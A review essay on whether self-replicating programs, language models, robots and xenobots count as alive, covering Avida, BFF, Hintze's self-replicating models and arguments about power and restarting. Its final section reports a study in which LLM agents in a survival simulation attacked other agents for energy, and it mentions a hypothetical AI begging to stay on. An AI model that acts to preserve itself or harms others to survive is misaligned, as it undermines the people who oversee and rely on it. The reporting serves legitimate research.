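The populations in the last row failed because selection did not favor the simpler functions from which EQU could evolve. They failed despite producing more different programs than the populations rewarded for all nine functions, an average of about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. In other runs, EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions the researchers left unrewarded, so no particular one was essential.

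Lenski and colleagues could trace every ancestor of a successful program, which nobody can do with fossils. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. Forty-five of those steps increased the program's rate of reproduction, 48 made no difference, and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU was one of the most harmful, destroying the program's ability to perform NAND and cutting its fitness by more than half. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost the new ability. EQU depended on 35 of that program's 60 instructions, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions.

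These results answer von Neumann's question about accumulating changes. A line of self-copying programs can become more capable than its ancestor through random errors, even when some of the errors are harmful at first. The researchers acknowledge that a critic might accuse them of biasing the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps.

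The Avida researchers claim less about life than Ray did. They call the programs "digital organisms" but say they differ from organic life in their genetic makeup, metabolism and environment. They say both have reproduction, mutation, inheritance and competition. They also speak of the programs' "energy" and "metabolism", but the energy is a right to execute more instructions, which the researchers grant for answers they have chosen in advance. Avida is therefore very little evidence that programs have a metabolism, though it is strong evidence that they can evolve. Ray had argued that selection by preset criteria like these could never be as creative as natural selection.

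### Replicators from random programs

People wrote the first replicator in both systems because replicators are hard to find by chance. Gupta and Adami (2026) report in *Can AI Detect Life?* that an exhaustive search of the about 5.4 trillion Avida programs with nine instructions found 36,171 that can reproduce, or roughly seven in a billion.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without a hand-written ancestor. Their main system, BFF, begins with a "soup" of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, and most of the rest do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the system joins random pairs of strings end to end, runs each pair as one program that can overwrite itself, then cuts the pair apart and returns both halves to the soup. It does not reward anything. A replicator here is a string that copies itself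 over its partner.

The researchers looked for replicators by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses much smaller than random bytes do. By this measure, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

Some of the random strings might have been replicators from the start. To check, the researchers ran another 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over in three. A replicator can also die out before it spreads. When they planted a hand-written one in each soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. If chance replicators spread about as well as the planted one, perhaps 14 of the 1,000 random soups contained one at the start (3 divided by 0.22), far too few to explain 400 takeovers. About half of the runs still ended in a takeover when the researchers turned off random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings. Agüera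 y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

The choice of programming language strongly affected whether replicators arose. In a variant of Forth, a one-byte program can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and no replicators arose. None arose in a modified SUBLEQ either, although a 25-byte replicator exists there.

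Two members of the team have since helped to revise its main conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds individual replicators before they spread. It runs a program beside random strings, runs the resulting copy beside new random strings, and continues for five generations to see whether the copies still match. This let them count how many programs each method had to produce, on average, before the first replicator appeared.

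| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Programs rewriting each other in BFF | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 improves the result in the last row by making it easier to begin with the reading and writing positions exactly one string apart, where a plain copying loop works without further adjustment. The paper reports a gain over BFF of about 25-fold, but its own counts give 53-fold. The lower figure seems to compare interactions in BFF, each of which tests two programs, with single random programs.

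Interaction is therefore not an especially good way of finding replicators, contrary to what the 2024 paper had suggested. It still beat unbiased random bytes by a factor of about six, and the random methods that did better relied on what the researchers knew about the language. But replicators need interaction to spread, because a replicator among isolated programs has nothing to write itself onto.

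Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treated the takeover of the soup as the transition from "pre-life" to "life". This test is easier to pass than Ray's because a takeover shows only that something is copying itself. In some runs, better replicators later displaced earlier ones, as would be expected if they were evolving, but the team described its evidence for growing complexity as anecdotal.

Detectors that run each program, such as Knierim's, are slow. A classifier can instead be trained to recognise replicators from their code alone. Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network on most of Avida's nine-instruction replicators and an equal number of programs that do not replicate. On programs it had not seen before, it made two errors in 7,236, an accuracy of 99.97%. The researchers then started from arbitrary programs, changed one instruction at a time, and kept each change that raised the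 network's confidence that the program was a replicator. Within 150 queries, this produced programs that the network classified as replicators with full confidence, but none of them could replicate. Most were three or four instructions away from the nearest real replicator. Six other kinds of classifier were also vulnerable, though the random forest was somewhat less so.

The high accuracy was misleading even when no one tried to fool the network. Both of its errors were false alarms, out of 3,618 programs that do not replicate. At that rate, a search through all 5.4 trillion programs would raise about three billion false alarms, or some 80,000 for every real replicator. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but false alarms would vastly outnumber real replicators at any plausible rate. Gupta and Adami are concerned about the search for life on other planets, where scientists have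 proposed using similar classifiers. They acknowledge that those classifiers work on chemical measurements, not sequences, so their experiment can only suggest a weakness in them.

### Language models that train their own offspring

Tierra's ancestor and BFF's strings do little besides copy themselves, but language models can do much more. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a manuscript submitted to *Artificial Life*, Hintze (2026) asks whether they could also be alive. He drops the word "chemical" from the Darwinian definition, so to count as alive the models have to reproduce, vary in ways their offspring inherit, and differ in reproductive success because of those variations.

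The simplest way for a model to reproduce is to copy its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. An AI agent with access to the file containing its weights can copy it and start a second instance, which can do the same. This is reproduction, but it can't lead to evolution, because the copy is exact. One instance may leave more copies than another because it runs on a faster computer, but its descendants don't inherit that advantage. After a thousand generations all the copies would still have the same weights, so selection would have had no differences to act on. By contrast, *Does self-replication imply evolvability? (2015)* states that no replicator in nature or in Avida reproduces without error, since noise is inevitable.

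Hintze therefore had his models reproduce through text. Given a fixed prompt, a model writes out a text that he calls its genome. The surrounding software, which he calls the box, runs this text as a program, and the program trains a new model to write out the same text. The genome serves both as instructions and as something to copy, as the description does in von Neumann's scheme. The box then prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats. Mutations arise because a language model picks each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes makes mistakes.

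Most of the models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and stored little information beyond their own genomes. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestral genomes and the box and ran the experiments, while Hintze reviewed the code and checked the results.

He first followed one family line for three generations, sampling 20 offspring genomes from each parent. Of the 60 genomes, 43 were exact copies. None of the other 17 produced a working model, because nearly every character of the genome was working code. He then added some text that the program ignores. A spelling mistake appeared in this text, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

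To test selection, Hintze needed a replicator with room to improve, so he used one that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome contained adjustable values that controlled how it trained its offspring, so a mistake in copying them would alter the training slightly instead of stopping it. Each population had 100 organisms with equal computing budgets. Each organism used part of its budget to train itself and the rest to produce offspring, and the next generation was drawn at random from all the offspring. Organisms that copied themselves accurately, or trained with less computing, left more working descendants.

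Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose to 92%. The population nearly failed in generations one to three, when it had only 7 to 12 working organisms. It recovered because of two mutations, each of which knocked out two of the adjustable values. Together they made the offspring larger and faster learners, which memorised the genome better. All 88 working organisms in the final generation had inherited both mutations. This was a single population with a genome designed to make such improvements possible, so the result shows that selection can work on these replicators but not how often it would.

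In an earlier experiment, an organism's chance of becoming a parent depended only on how little computation it used for training. A mutant that had almost stopped training took 99 of the 100 places for parents. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population went extinct one generation later.

Selection also improved an ability other than copying. Hintze gave one line a control table for a small game in which it had to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. Its score rose from about chance to perfect in 107 steps. The language models could carry an adaptation and pass it on, but an ordinary program making simple random changes found one about as quickly.

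### The populations that stopped mutating

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation. Hintze also tried using the weights themselves as the genome. The weights produce a short program that copies them and alters a few at random. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The organisms played the same game with the falling blocks, and their average score rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%.

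At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a change to the copying program had turned the line that alters the weights into a comment, which the computer skips, so from then on every child was identical to its parent.

Immediate differences in reproduction can explain this without foresight. As an invented example, suppose mutations kill 30% of the offspring in an ordinary line and none in a line that has stopped mutating. The second line then grows 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. After ten generations, its size relative to the first line has increased about 35-fold. The mutations it gives up might have been useful eventually, but that possible benefit doesn't affect which line grows faster now. When Hintze tried to prevent this outcome by stopping organisms identical to their parents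 from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out.

Selection favours lower mutation rates in organisms too, but the resources needed for accurate copying and the influence of chance keep their rates above zero. Programs don't have this limit, so their rates can fall to zero. The 12 populations had evolved into replicators that can't adapt, as a copied weight file is from the beginning.

Before the change, these populations could evolve, so they were alive by Hintze's standard. Afterward they reproduced more reliably but no longer met the Darwinian definition. One can accept that result or take it as a reason to think that the capacity to evolve is a poor test of whether an individual thing is alive. Mules raise the same difficulty because they are alive but usually sterile.

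### A pre-trained model and its child

Hintze also used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pre-trained model with 600 million weights. Unlike the models in the earlier experiments, it was one that a person could usefully talk to. A text can't hold all the information in such a model, so the child model began with random weights and trained on passages that its parent had generated, along with the genome.

The child learned the genome well. After about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of the genomes it wrote worked and many were exact. It learned much less of its parent's knowledge, recovering about a third of the parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, for example, that would put the child at 35%. The child did best on text resembling what its parent tends to write unprompted, and it kept more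 of the facts on which the parent's confidence had been highest.

More training might help, but it is unclear how much. One curve fitted to the results levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits equally well. Elsewhere, Hintze estimates that five times as much training would give the child about two thirds of its parent's knowledge, which seems to conflict with the first curve unless it refers to a different measure. He measured only one generation in full, and he expects each further generation to lose more.

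Hintze estimates that a population of 100 of the better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The models that can write a genome also take too much computing to copy. The Qwen model could not write its genome until Hintze fine-tuned it to do so, and the smallest model that did write a working one was 45 times larger.

Hintze concludes that a language model can be a Darwinian replicator, and that his replicators meet the definition as viruses and digital organisms do. This is a fair reading for the tiny models, in which he observed inheritance, variation and selection. He showed that a pre-trained parent model can produce a weaker child that carries the genome, but no population of such models has evolved. Language models in everyday use also do not reproduce this way, so the result gives no reason to call them alive.

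### Whether the host environment does the real work

Every program described here depends on a host environment that people built.

| System | The environment provides | The program provides |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Memory, processor time, random errors, deletion | Measuring and copying itself |
| Avida | The same, plus rewards for logic functions | Copying itself, performing the functions |
| BFF | Pairing, running and separating the strings | Writing itself over its partner |
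| Hintze's models | Running the genome, prompting the model, drawing the next generation | The training program and the text of the genome |

A critic could say that the programming language does most of the copying and the programs are merely what gets copied. The one-byte Forth replicator is the clearest case, because it copies itself with a single operation that the designers built into the language. *Self-replication and Computational Universality (2025)* contrasts such programs with the automata of von Neumann and Langton, where the rule is comparatively simple and general and the replicator itself contains the constructor. That description fits von Neumann's automaton better than Langton's, whose rule was made for loops, but the contrast with the Forth replicator still holds.

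The objection is decisive against some systems. When engineers use a genetic algorithm to improve bus timetables, an outside program copies and alters the candidate timetables. Hintze points out that such a timetable isn't alive, because it can't replicate itself. Tierra is different, since its operating system never copies a program. A parasite without a copying routine leaves no offspring unless a neighbour has one, so the routine must be doing something that the operating system does not. In Hintze's main population, exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92% while the box followed the same rules throughout. Those rules can't account for the rise, which came from differences between genomes.

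This shows that the programs take part in their own reproduction and evolution, but they still need a great deal of help. Hintze answers that all living things need help, so nothing would count as self-replicating if dependence on an environment ruled it out. A virus relies on a cell for materials, for its entire metabolism and for the machinery that copies it. Humans need a mate and certain amino acids that their bodies can't make.

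The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison with viruses. Humans take raw material from their environment, breaking down the protein they eat and building new tissue from the parts with energy their bodies extract from food. Hintze's models receive finished machinery, including a computer that runs their code, has its own power supply and stores the results. Viruses also depend on machinery they did not build, which is why it is disputed whether they are alive. The analogy can therefore persuade only people who already count viruses as living because they evolve.

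The reply also works only for part of the Darwinian definition. NASA's wording requires a "self-sustaining" system. Hintze reduces this requirement to self-replication together with evolution, arguing that no organism sustains itself without outside help. Organisms do need outside help, but they use it to repair and rebuild themselves, and he did not test whether his models could do the same.

Hintze compares language models with the other definitions of life. He finds them not so different from organisms on the thermodynamic view, because they need energy and training turns electrical energy into the order of a finished model. A defender of that view could answer that the computer, not the model, uses the energy, and that a stored model does nothing to preserve its own order. Under Gánti's model, they have information but no metabolism or membrane. Hintze thinks they come close to meeting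 the autopoietic definition because language models already write some of the code and data used to train other language models, although he grants that they do not build the files that serve as their boundary. However, writing training data for a successor contributes to reproduction, not to self-production.

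## Robots and other physical machines that reproduce

A physical machine that copies itself has to obtain material for the copy and energy to move and join it, whereas a program that copies itself needs free memory, which the computer already has. So far, engineers have mostly avoided both problems by supplying finished parts and power themselves.

### Blocks, trains and cubes

The simplest physical replicator is two pieces of plywood hooked together. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger published the design in 1957, and *From Idea to Reality* explains how it works. The blocks come in two shapes, A and B, which can hook together as A-B or B-A, and they lie in a channel too low for one to pass over another. Shaking the channel makes loose blocks collide, but they never link unless a linked pair is already there. That pair tilts the loose blocks that hit it so that they hook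 together in the same order. The shaking supplies the energy, and copying stops when the loose blocks run out.

Each pair passes on only the order of its blocks, about the smallest inheritance possible. Penrose later built longer chains that copied themselves roughly as DNA strands do, and he argued that natural selection could act on mutations in them. The Montreal Gazette called the implications of his work "tremendous—and a little terrifying". Penrose regarded all these devices as actual self-reproducing machines, not as models.

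*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes a later system that doesn't need anyone to shake it. Plastic pieces containing magnets float in a fluid whose temperature rises and falls. The pieces form double strands when the fluid is cooler. Warming separates the strands, and each then acts as a template for a new partner strand.

In 1958 the chemist Homer Jacobson made a replicator from a model railway. Two kinds of car circulated on the track, and a coupled pair on a siding switched the track to divert one car of each kind onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. The cars already contained the instructions and the machinery. Jacobson observed that his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, the reverse of organisms.

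His remark also applies to the best-known self-reproducing robot, which came from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University and was reported in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005). The robot is a stack of four cubes, each about four inches on a side. Each cube can swivel along a diagonal cut and has electromagnets for gripping other cubes. According to Cornell's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the stack copies itself by bending over, setting its top cube on the table, and adding more cubes from "feeding stations" that the experimenters keep filled. The robot can't reach over another of its own height, so the half-built copy helps by standing itself up. The robot draws power through contacts in the table.

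A robot made of four cubes copies itself in two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. That is faster than any known bacterium divides, but a bacterium has to make its parts. The robot is supplied with cubes that each contain a motor, magnets and a processor holding the complete program for replication, so it copies only their arrangement. It does not have to duplicate its own description, as von Neumann's machine did, because the program is already in every cube.

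*Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes a Lego robot with the same limitation. The robot follows lines on the floor and assembles a working copy of itself from four ready-made sections, one of which contains a controller that people have already programmed.

In reply to doubts about whether the cubes really self-replicate, Lipson said that self-replication is a continuum. He and his colleagues pointed out that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. But the cubes never make their own motors, whereas a rabbit makes its own muscles even in an ideal forest.

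### Closure, and a printer that can't make its motors

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of a machine's parts and production steps that the machine provides for itself. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse approached the same issue by looking at the machine's host environment. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on work since the 1960s, explains that he called this environment the *Rahmen*, or frame. A replicator is more autonomous if its frame is simpler.

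A 3D printer shows why closure is hard to measure and even harder to complete. In the RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer began at the University of Bath in 2005, people build printers using plastic parts made by other such printers. Suppose a printer has 100 parts. It can print 60 of them, and its owner buys the other 40, including five motors and a circuit board. Its closure is 60% by number of parts, but if the printed parts weigh 2 kg and the whole printer weighs 10 kg, its closure is only 20% by weight.

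Counting production steps gives a lower figure than counting parts. If making each part is one step and fitting it in place is another, a new 100-part printer takes 200 steps, of which the old printer performs 60, or 30%. But making a chip takes hundreds of steps. If the chips on the board add 500 steps, the same printer's share falls to 60 out of 700, or less than 9%. A closure figure therefore means little unless the counting method is reported with it.

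Suppose the owner has 20 spare motors and each printer takes a week to make the parts for another. One printer becomes two, then four, then five. Growth then stops because no motors are left, and more plastic would not restart it. A printer with 99% closure would also stop once the remaining 1% ran out, although its owner would have less to supply for each copy.

That saving matters most where deliveries are expensive. Ellery wants to send a self-replicating machine to the Moon, and he treats the 3D printing of electric motors from basic materials as the key step. But a machine that makes motors needs extra equipment, which it must also be able to make. The computer scientist Michael Arbib called this the fixed point problem of components. Adding a tool brings a design closer to closure only if the number of old parts it lets the machine make exceeds the number of new parts it adds. According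 to *More Recent Developments*, as of about 2020 no printer could generally produce a complete robot, including its electronics, motors and power source, without help.

In 1956, Edward Moore proposed a machine with nearly full closure, an "artificial living plant" that would extract raw materials from air, water and soil, refine them using sunlight, make its own parts and assemble a duplicate. He thought developing it might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, but seventy years later nobody has built one.

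### Frog cells that gather other cells

One way to avoid the problem of making parts is to start with living ones. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took stem cells from African clawed frog embryos. In mild salt water, about 3,000 of these cells form a ball and grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that make the ball swim. The researchers put 12 of these balls, which are one kind of "xenobot", in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls over five days. Without the parent balls in the dish, the loose cells formed no offspring.

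The cells run on energy stores from the mother frog's eggs, and these stores last 10 to 14 days. Each round of replication takes about a week, and the researchers move the offspring to a fresh dish with new loose cells. Four of five trials produced one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each round, until they were too small to swim.

An evolutionary algorithm running in a simulator then found that C-shaped parents should do better. The team carved some by hand, and three trials produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the shortest trial. The offspring did not inherit the C-shape and were ordinary balls. The improvement came from the larger first generation that the C-shaped parents produced.

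The parents also contribute no cells to their offspring. An offspring's genes come from the frogs whose embryos supplied the loose cells, so the xenobot that pushed those cells together is not its genetic parent. Selection therefore has very little inherited variation to act on. Yet xenobots are the only replicators in this section whose parts repair themselves and use food stores as an organism does. They are also poor evidence about whether a machine could come to life, since every cell was alive at the start. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and their colleagues disagree about what they made. Kriegman writes of a self-replicating robot, Michael Levin of a "proto-organism", and Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" altogether.

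### Robots that grow by adding parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, note that organisms take in material and expel waste, while a typical robot keeps the body it was built with. They set two conditions for what they call robot metabolism. The robot must grow without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

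The Truss Link is a robot component, a battery-powered bar that extends from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. In the main demonstration, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined, crawled off a ledge and folded up into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two thirds faster. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped a link that stood in for a dead one and replaced it with a link it had found.

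A human operator controlled all of this from a keyboard. Folding the tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the team adjusted the track and the operator learned the controls. It worked on the sixth try after the last adjustment. Wyder and colleagues conclude that links moving at random could also "grow" on their own, given enough time. Their simulation gives little support for this, because 2,000 random runs of 20 minutes each produced no tetrahedron. The chance of one forming in a given run is probably below about 0.15%, and it could be far lower.

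The links came closest to reproduction when a seven-link robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of six links while they closed into a tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes and succeeded in three of ten attempts once the team had settled on a setup. The new robot lacked its helper's walking stick, so it was not yet a copy. "Metabolism" is a loose term for the process, because the robots take in whole links and never break material down or build it up.

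| Machine | What gets copied | What people supply | Energy | Time per copy | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks | The order of two blocks | Cut blocks, a channel | Shaking | Depends on the shaking | Until the blocks run out |
| Cornell cubes | A stack of four | Programmed cubes | Powered table | 2.5 minutes | One shown |
| 3D printer | Its plastic parts | Motors, chips, plastic, assembly | Mains electricity | Days, plus assembly | Several, with people building each |
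| Xenobots | A swimming ball of cells | Living cells, fresh dishes | Stores from the egg | About a week | One to four |
| Truss Links | A tetrahedron, with a robot's help | Finished links, an operator | Batteries | About 10 minutes | One |

### Butler's clover and bees

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a writer in an imaginary country argues that machines already have a reproductive system, even though they need people to reproduce. Red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, he says, and nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. The bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and people may be part of the machines' in the same way. The writer admits that no thimble ever made another thimble, but replies that a complicated machine is more like a city than a single creature, so we shouldn't expect it to have one parent of its own kind.

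Butler is right that something can need another species to reproduce and still be alive. Growers propagate seedless bananas by planting shoots from old plants, and those varieties would probably disappear without growers, yet a banana plant is plainly alive. The comparison with machines fails because the helper's role is different. A clover plant grows the flower, makes the nectar that attracts the bee, and produces the pollen that the bee moves. The seed can then grow from soil, water and sunlight without bees, just as a banana shoot can once someone has planted it.

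People do most of the organizing when a printer is used to make another printer. A person keeps the design file, decides to make the new printer, buys the motors, assembles the parts and finds out why it doesn't work. Inheritance also depends on people. A bent bracket on one printer isn't passed on to the next, but if someone edits the file, every later printer made from it has the change. Designs certainly spread and change because people favor useful machines, much as bees favor some flowers, and someone defending Butler could say that machines therefore evolve. But people store the designs, alter them and carry them out, so they are reproducing a product, partly by using the product itself.

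The city argument is stronger, because a group of machines might make every member of the group even if none copies itself. Zuse planned a workshop of this kind. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how Henry Ford's Rouge plant came close to making everything for its products, taking in ore, coal and rubber and turning out finished cars. The book also rejects the objection that a manufacturing economy can't demonstrate closure because it includes humans. An economy may well show that some collection of people and machines can remake all its parts, but it is then the whole collection that reproduces, and its human members were already alive. Butler's conclusion about machines would require a collection in which people did no more than the bee does.

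### Whether a self-reproducing daughter is enough

Strazewski (2019), in *The Essence of Systems Chemistry*, sets a less demanding standard. If someone shows him a robot that gives birth to a similar daughter, which can reproduce in turn, he will "be happy to call her alive". He is a chemist who studies self-sustaining mixtures of molecules, yet he warns his colleagues against calling those mixtures alive.

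The Cornell robot nearly qualifies. Its copy consists of the same cubes running the same program, so it could presumably make another if someone refilled the feeding stations. The Penrose blocks suggest more clearly that reproduction is not enough for life. When the box holding them is shaken, a hooked pair of plywood blocks causes another pair to form, and the new pair can do the same. The pair is not a robot, but it meets Strazewski's requirement for reproduction, and it seems implausible that the plywood is alive.

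To count as alive, Strazewski says, chemicals must carry highly variable information, pass it on with few enough errors to preserve it, and be capable of open-ended evolution. Spheres or rods of unchanging composition that replicate "over and over again" are not alive in his view. He doesn't say why a robot should face an easier test. He may assume that any robot able to give birth would have to be very complicated. Or he may not have meant his remark about robots as a definition, since the essay is playful throughout and he had just mentioned self-repairing robots.

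None of the machines here would pass if robots had to meet the chemical standard. A few successors to Penrose's machines could in theory transmit mutations, but according to *More Recent Developments*, they copy themselves too slowly and need surroundings too specialised to evolve significantly without much more work.

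## What cutting the power shows

A computer stops when someone unplugs it, which can seem enough to show that it isn't alive. At least three arguments rest on that fact. The dependence argument is that a computer needs an outside power supply. The restart argument is that a computer never dies, because people can stop it and start it again. The indifference argument is that a computer does nothing itself to secure its power.

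Four observations help to tell these arguments apart: whether activity stops when the supply ends, whether the structure decays during the interruption, whether activity resumes when the supply returns, and whether the system acted beforehand to keep its supply. The supply is electricity for a supercomputer, oxygen for a mouse, processor time for a self-copying program such as Ray's, a host cell for a virus, and water for a tardigrade, an animal no more than about a millimetre long that often lives in moss.

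| | Activity stops? | Structure decays? | Activity resumes? | Acted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with saved data | At once | Working memory quickly, hardware and saved data over years | Yes, from the last save | Only through backup systems that engineers installed |
| Mouse | Within minutes | Soon afterwards | No, except after a very short interruption | Yes, it seeks food and air and stores fat |
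| Dried tardigrade | Yes, as far as anyone can measure | Slowly | Often | It prepares its body for drying |
| Virus particle | It has none outside a cell | Slowly or quickly, depending on the virus and the conditions | It starts inside a cell | No |
| Paused replicating program | At once | Not while the memory or disk holds | Yes, exactly where it stopped | Some compete for processor time, none for electricity |

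On the first three observations, the dried tardigrade resembles the supercomputer more than it resembles the mouse. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tardigrade still has fuel in its body but can't burn it without water.

### Needing a supply

The dependence argument fails because every organism needs a supply too. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, give a good counterexample while arguing for something else. They imagine a world with only one working plug. An AI that says it is conscious and begs to stay on needs it, and so does an incubator holding a baby born at 36 weeks. They would unplug the AI. The baby may need the plug as much as the AI does, yet nobody doubts that the baby is alive.

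A healthy mouse carries its own reserves and finds its own food, but a computer doesn't always need a constant connection to an outside supply either. A laptop also carries reserves, and a data centre could have solar panels on its roof. Bekkers and Ciaunica ask where an AI ends, and whether it includes the data centre or even the power station. If the power station is part of the system, the outside supply is fuel instead of electricity, much as a mouse's is food. Using energy is also only the weakest sense of metabolism that the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes, so it is poor evidence on either side.

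### Stopping and starting again

De Collibus makes the restart argument about language models in *Are Large Language Models "alive"?*, where he remarks that people can turn a model off, restart it or disable it without its being "alive" or "dead" at all. His main argument is that living things evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, so intelligence doesn't by itself produce life. He adds that simulated life is still far too simple for the question to make sense, since programmers are struggling to simulate even *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long.

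Hintze agrees that a model's fluency is not evidence of life but rejects the demand for complexity, because viruses and digital organisms evolve even though they are far simpler than a worm. This answers the point about complexity but not the one about restarting. Biologists can answer that with cryptobiosis, a state in which an organism shows no measurable metabolism but can later revive.

Megumu Tsujimoto, Satoshi Imura and Hiroshi Kanda of Japan's National Institute of Polar Research (2016) revived two tardigrades and an egg from Antarctic moss that had spent 30.5 years at −20 °C. One animal died 20 days after being rehydrated, and the other reproduced repeatedly. The egg hatched, and the tardigrade that emerged later laid 15 eggs, seven of which hatched. The press release *Animals revived after being in a frozen state for over 30 years* (2016) mentions the animals' slow recovery and the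 slow hatching of the first egg laid after the revival as signs that damage had built up.

Drying can have the same effect as freezing. A dried tardigrade may contain only 1% to 3% water by weight. *The Physical, Chemical and Physiological Limits of Life* lists tardigrades and rotifers (microscopic animals that live in water and damp soil) that recovered after nine years dried, and a nematode (roundworm) that recovered after 39 years.

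The longest interruption reported for an animal is about 46,000 years. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* (Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes roundworms from a fossil rodent burrow about 40 metres below the surface. The date comes from plant material in the burrow, so it applies to the worms only if they froze at the same time and no younger worms got in later. The researchers argue that it does apply, because the deposit was undisturbed and had never thawed. They have since bred the worms for more than 100 generations. Even if the date is wrong, the 30-year tardigrades support the same point.

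These experiments refute the restart argument. If being able to stop and start again showed that something was never alive, then tardigrades and *C. elegans*, the worm De Collibus uses as a benchmark for complexity, would not be alive. Shatilovich and colleagues dried *C. elegans* larvae and stored them at −80 °C for 480 days with no significant loss of viability. After thawing, the worms grew and had about as many offspring as worms that had never been frozen.

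One could object that an organism with "no measurable metabolism" may still have a little. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* (Cannone, Corinti and colleagues, 2017) defines cryptobiosis as the ceasing of all metabolic processes, but no instrument can establish an exact zero. The damage in the frozen tardigrades suggests that repair, at least, had stopped or nearly stopped. Anyone who relies on this objection also has to say that a dried tardigrade is alive because of chemical activity too slight to measure.

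A better version of the restart argument concerns death. A dried worm can die in storage, and water then won't revive it, but a program seems unable to die. A language model is a good example, because it stops computing after every reply and its weights can run on a different computer the next day. Bekkers and Ciaunica ask whether a conscious model would have to die each time it finished an answer.

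But the program is safe because it has backups. Microbiologists keep bacteria in freezers and thaw a little when they need it. Any single cell can die, but they can restart the strain as long as one good vial is left. A saved program is like the strain, while a particular run of it, including everything in working memory, is more like the cell, because it is lost for good if the power fails before it is saved.

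### Securing the supply

Organisms that survive a shortage often prepare for it. Larvae of *C. elegans* can survive severe drying only if they first spend about four days in slightly less humid air. During that time they turn stored fat into trehalose, a sugar that helps protect them. Shatilovich and colleagues found that the permafrost worms do much the same, raising their trehalose up to 20-fold, though a few survived without preparation. According to *Dissolved Gases and Ice Fracturing During the Freezing of a Multicellular Organism*, tardigrades must not dry or freeze too fast, because their bodies have to go through many steps in a particular order.

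Similarly, a laptop with a low battery copies its working memory to disk and shuts down. A robot vacuum cleaner goes further and drives back to its charger. The indifference argument is therefore false if it means that no machine acts to keep its power supply. It could instead mean that machines do so only because engineers wrote the rule. Language models are a more interesting case for that version, because nobody has to write the rule for them.

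*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests this in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which agents compete for food on a grid. At each step, a language model reads a description of its agent's surroundings and chooses an action. Staying put uses one unit of energy, moving uses two, and finding food adds 50. Masumori and Ikegami set no goal in the prompt, but they do tell the model that an agent whose energy drops below zero will "die" and that killing another agent is a way to get energy.

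In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units of energy each and there was no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The researchers then added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attacks fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%.

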